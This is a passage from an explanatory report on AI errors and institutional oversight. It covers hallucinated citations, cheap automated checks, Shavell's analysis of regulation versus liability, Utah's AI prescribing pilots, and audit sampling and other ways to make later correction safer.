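| Companies: chatbots and reports | No share measured | How many errors there are |

These percentages can't be used to rank the institutions, because they are shares of different things. The arXiv figure and the first journal figure, both from Zhao and colleagues, concern checks before publication. The insurers' figure covers all denials, including correct ones.

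The most informative figures come from cases where a list of known errors exists. DEWR had paid 63% of the people on its list, far above the journals' 1.6%. But an ombudsman was watching DEWR, while most of the journals had probably not yet heard about their errors.

Almost all of these shares were measured only once, so they can't show whether correction is keeping pace with AI use. Insurance is an exception, because there is an earlier figure. In 2019, appeals reversed about 6% of Medicare Advantage denials, a smaller share than in the later measurement. The share may have risen because insurers corrected more of their mistakes, or because they made more of them.

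For scientific references, there is clearer evidence that errors are increasing than that corrections are. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that hallucinated references were levelling off in their data, which end in August 2025. They concluded that submissions and hallucinated references had grown much faster than arXiv's ability to screen them. In a separate count, Topaz found that biomedical papers with such references were still becoming more common in early 2026.

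### Why correction might still catch up

An optimist could argue that most of this evidence comes from an unusual period, when millions of people began using a new tool before they understood its faults. Models are now better, checking is getting easier, and people have had time to learn.

#### Better models

The Gemini 4 results support the first part of this argument by showing that a capable model can usually decline to answer when it lacks the answer. If most people used models like that, the error rate could fall faster than the number of documents grows. In the worked example, tripling the documents would not increase the number of errors if the error rate fell by more than two-thirds, and Argon's share of wrong answers is about an eighth of Claude Opus 5.5's.

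But people may prefer a model that answers more questions, and OpenAI's newest models guess at more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly. The recent fall in Charlotin's quarterly court figures is the best sign that better models are already reducing errors in practice, though cases added late could still erase much of that fall.

#### Cheap checking

Checking has become much cheaper. *Commit or Abstain?* tested "decision models", which choose between given options and attach a probability to each instead of writing text. The models were given a passage from a court opinion and had to choose which of five descriptions matched what the cited case had decided. The best decision model was right 88.1% of the time and cost about one cent per 1,000 questions, while the best ordinary language model was right 88.2% of the time and cost about 66 cents.

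At that price, asking one such question about each of the 111 million references in Zhao's study would cost roughly $1,300. The cost of running a model is therefore unlikely to stop publishers from checking their archives. They would also have to obtain the cited works, many of which require a subscription, and have people deal with the results.

The models are also less reliable when none of the options is right, as happens when a writer cites the wrong case. On test questions with the correct description removed, the ordinary language models still chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, the most cautious decision model, did so 30% of the time, but it also rejected 26% of the correct descriptions. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved the number of wrong citations but sent more questions to a person for review.

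Easy checks would help most if writers used them before filing or publishing. Suppose they removed 90% of the 750 errors in the tripled example. People would notice 15 of the remaining 75, well within the staff's capacity, and the backlog would grow by 60 a month instead of 670. Older errors would stay until someone searched for them.

Zhao and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about automated checks for nonexistent references. They are much less hopeful about detecting real sources cited for claims they don't support, and think the gap between what AI can produce and what checkers can detect is probably widening.

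#### Learned caution

Many people who submit fake citations have never been to court before. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI writing were substantially more likely than others to come from first-time filers, at least in the categories of cases studied. People who have been embarrassed by a fake citation have good reason to check the next one, but if new people keep arriving, the average filer may never become more careful. The same could happen in science, where researchers whose papers contain hallucinated references are more likely than others to have no earlier publications.

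Those complaints also contained more citations than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1% compared with 53.6%). This suggests that the documents looked more professional than they were, which a first-time filer has little experience to judge. Dismissal doesn't mean that the citations were fake.

Instructions at filing could reach such people before they make a mistake. Since 20 October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose this and check that the material is accurate, according to Dynamic Business. The Commission could test whether this works by checking a random sample of claims from before and after that date and recording how many came from first-time filers.

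## When can oversight safely rely on correcting errors later?

The Fair Work Commission's new rule requires people to check AI-assisted documents before filing them. This takes everyone some time, including the many whose documents contain no errors. Correcting errors afterwards takes work only when someone finds one, but by then the error may have done harm.

### Safety rules and liability for harm

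Economists studied a similar choice long before modern AI. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an article that a law journal published in 1984, compared two ways for governments to reduce accidents. They can set safety rules that businesses must follow before they act, or let victims sue afterwards. The better choice depends on four things:

- whether businesses or regulators know more about the risk
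- whether businesses could pay for all the harm they cause
- whether victims would actually sue
- how much each system costs to run

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put this into mathematics. A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will spend money on safety as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. But a company that might escape a lawsuit, or can't afford to pay in full, sees a smaller cost:

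expected cost to the company = chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller

Suppose a $10,000 test would cut the chance of a $1 million accident from 5% to 2%. It would prevent $30,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if victims sue only one time in five, the test saves the company just $6,000, so the company skips it. The same happens if victims always sue but the company has only $200,000 to pay them.

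Safety rules avoid this problem, but a regulator that can't see each company's risks has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell concludes that governments should usually set a moderate minimum standard and use liability to make the riskier companies do more. Adding liability to the rules achieves nothing if it is too weak to have that effect.

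Liability is often weak for errors caused by AI. Shavell notes that victims may not sue when harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people, and both are common when software makes the mistake. Correcting errors afterward can do more than liability, because an agency can restore a benefit as well as pay for the damage. But it also fails if nobody finds the error or if it is too late to undo the harm.

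### A rule for choosing

To decide whether to check first, an institution needs to know how much harm an average error does if it relies on later correction:

average harm per error = (share reversed × harm done before reversal) + (share never reversed × permanent harm)

The second part covers errors that nobody finds and those that nobody can undo. Relying on later correction is worthwhile only if:

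error rate × share of errors a check would catch × average harm per error < cost of checking first

The cost of checking includes any harm from the delay. The figures below are made up and assume that a check catches 80% of errors.

| | Mistaken $50 refund | Wrongly refused benefit | Wrong medicine that causes permanent injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI decisions that are wrong | 2% | 5% | 0.01% |
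| Share of errors later reversed | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Harm per error if reversed | $5 | $2,000 | Not applicable |
| Harm per error if never reversed | $50 | $20,000 | $5 million |
| Average harm per error | $36.50 | $16,400 | $5 million |
| Harm a check prevents, per decision | $0.58 | $656 | $400 |
| Cost of a check | $3 | $60 | $40 |

The shop should pay refunds immediately and accept some losses. The benefits agency should check every refusal before sending it. Better appeals would reduce the benefit of checking, but even if they reversed 90% of the wrong refusals, a $60 check would still prevent $152 of harm.

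The agency may still prefer to rely on appeals, because claimants suffer most of the harm. If each successful appeal costs the agency $300 in staff time, skipping the check costs it only about $2.40 per refusal. It has the same reason to be careless as a company that expects few lawsuits. The calculation also counts every dollar equally, although losing $1,000 hurts a person on benefits much more than it hurts the agency.

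In the medical example, finding the error sooner can protect the next patient but can't help the one already injured. Even so, the rule doesn't require checking every decision that could do permanent harm. If only one decision in a million caused such an injury, a $40 check would prevent $4 of harm on average. But it would take about three million decisions without an injury to be 95% confident that injuries are this rare.

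### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from a company called Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The pilot has three stages, starting with checks in advance and moving to later review, according to the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

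| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | One physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a person |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also describes monthly samples in the third stage, but *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (Bruce and ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports weekly ones. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the third can't begin before 28 December.

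To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians approve every prescription.

Utah chose a treatment for which later correction is relatively safe. The state office says the more harm a wrong answer could do, and the harder that harm is to undo, the less willing it is to test that use of AI. Nolla's system can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and it blocks or refers patients who are pregnant, under 18 or have severe acne. A patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream can usually just stop using it. But mistaking a more serious condition for acne could do more lasting harm by delaying treatment.

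The pilot also combines safety rules with liability, much as Shavell recommended. Utah's agreement for the pilot (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service and requires it to carry malpractice insurance or set aside its own money for claims. These terms make Nolla more likely to be able to pay an injured patient, but the patient still has to realise that the prescription caused the injury and decide to sue.

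#### How much the first stages can prove

A hundred patients are too few to show that serious harm is rare. If 3% of patients had a serious adverse event, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Even if none of the first 500 patients had one, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 170.

Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure, because physicians disagree with each other. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from Doctronic recommends whether to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended in the first five months. When they didn't, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. A system could therefore fall short of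 95% agreement partly because its reviewers were unusually strict, or pass because they had got used to approving its recommendations.

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state office says it has met the board to work through its concerns. The office has also tightened the test for letting the system act without prior approval. Doctronic now needs 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medications, rather than 250 in total, most of which could have been for a few common drugs.

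### What a sample can find

Once physicians review only a sample, most prescriptions get no routine review. The chance that a random sample contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size)

| Error rate | Chance that a sample of 50 contains an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 277 | 17% | About 830 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | About 30,000 |

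Topaz's team found fabricated references in one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026. That rate illustrates what a 10% sample could miss, though it is not an estimate for Nolla's system. If the system had a similar error rate and issued 500 prescriptions a month for nine months, the longest the third stage could last without an extension, about 16 of the 4,500 prescriptions would be wrong. The monthly samples of 50 would have an 80% chance of including at least one wrong prescription, but on average they would include fewer than two. Patients who received the others would have to notice the errors themselves.

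The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they miss half, they need to check about 1,660 prescriptions instead of 830 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

A small sample is much better at revealing common faults. If a software update made one prescription in ten wrong, the next sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one of the errors. A fault that affects only a small group of patients, such as those whose skin tone the system reads badly, could still go unnoticed. Reviewers can reduce that risk by sampling each group separately, as Utah now counts Doctronic's prescriptions by type of medication.

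### The case for acting first

Checking in advance helps only if the people checking catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies do harm by making faulty systems seem safe and letting agencies and suppliers avoid blame when something goes wrong.

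The first objection doesn't weaken the case for checking as much as one might expect. In the benefits example, reviewers who caught only 20% of wrong refusals instead of 80% would still prevent $164 of harm for each $60 check. Checking would be worthwhile unless they caught fewer than about 7%. But the example doesn't account for Green's second objection. If an agency adopts a bad system because an official will approve each decision, the official's presence may lead to more errors than it prevents.

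Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, rather than let it act and fix the mistakes later. They would have to show evidence that any human oversight works and get approval through a democratic public process. This moves the main check from each decision to the choice of system. An agency could get evidence about its oversight by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' work and counting how many they catch.

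Checking first also causes delay, which can be harmful. In an article by Medical Economics (2026), Doctronic argues that someone who runs out of blood pressure pills and can't see a doctor for three weeks may skip doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Doctronic has a financial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but the danger is real. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits.

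Advance checks can also make mistakes of their own. Prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, for example, delays care and sometimes refuses it wrongly.

Some faults appear only in real use, as Waymo's did on closed freeways. An institution that waits until it has found every fault may never act, so it makes sense to begin with few people and low stakes, as Utah did.

### Making later correction safer

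Several changes could reduce the harm from acting first. Each deals with a different weakness, and some create new problems.

#### Random audits

Random audits don't depend on complaints. They should cover refusals as well as approvals, because a sample of prescriptions would miss patients whom the system wrongly left untreated. Someone other than the company should choose the cases, since the company could pick easy ones. Utah uses outside auditors and academic health organisations to review decision records with patients' identities removed.

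An audit corrects only the cases in the sample, so it is most useful for deciding whether a system may keep running and whether people should go back to approving each decision.

#### Limits on volume

A regulator could limit how many decisions a system makes so that staff have time to correct the errors. If 0.5% of decisions are wrong and staff can correct 80 a month, the limit would be 16,000 decisions a month.

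The regulator should base the limit on an audit's estimate of total errors. If it counted only the errors that people notice, say one in five, the limit would rise to 80,000, and the institution could raise it further by looking less carefully.

Such a limit would not work for courts, which can't turn away lawsuits when they are busy.

#### Reopening similar cases

When one appeal exposes a fault, the agency could be required to search for everyone else affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to apply. For Nolla, one wrong prescription in a monthly sample could trigger a review of all patients who gave similar answers or had similar scans.

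If the similar cases are hard to identify, as they may be when a language model made the error, the agency could recheck every decision from the same version of the model. It would also have to decide how to handle errors in people's favour. People would have reason to fear having their files reopened if it could leave them with a new debt, so a fair rule might let the agency increase past payments but not take money back.

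#### Delayed effect

An institution can announce a decision before it takes effect, so that people have time to object before it does harm. For example, an agency could keep paying a benefit until the appeal deadline has passed. This would help people who already receive the benefit, but new applicants would still go without it while they wait.

A judge could likewise show the lawyers a draft ruling. Mississippi's lawyers found the false material in Judge Wingate's order within two days, so even a week's delay would probably have exposed it in time. But that order was meant to block a law immediately, and a week's delay matters most in such cases. A week might also be too short, since the objection in the CorMedix case took 22 days. And a delay is useless if nobody reads the draft carefully. In the California dog case, the losing side's own lawyer wrote the order that contained the fake citations.

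#### Duties to notify

People can't object to an error they don't know about. A useful notice would tell them that AI contributed to the decision, which facts the decision relied on and how to challenge it. Ana, the applicant whose AI summary dropped the word "not" from her doctor's statement, could have spotted the mistake in a minute if the refusal had included that summary. A general statement that the agency uses AI would not have helped her.

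Institutions that find an error later could also be required to tell everyone affected, including those who relied on the decision. This duty would give companies another reason not to look for errors, but outside audits and lower penalties for companies that find and report their own errors would help counter that.

The time limit for objections could also start only once the notice has given people the information they need to recognise the error. They would still have to act promptly, but they would not be penalised for missing something they had no way to see.
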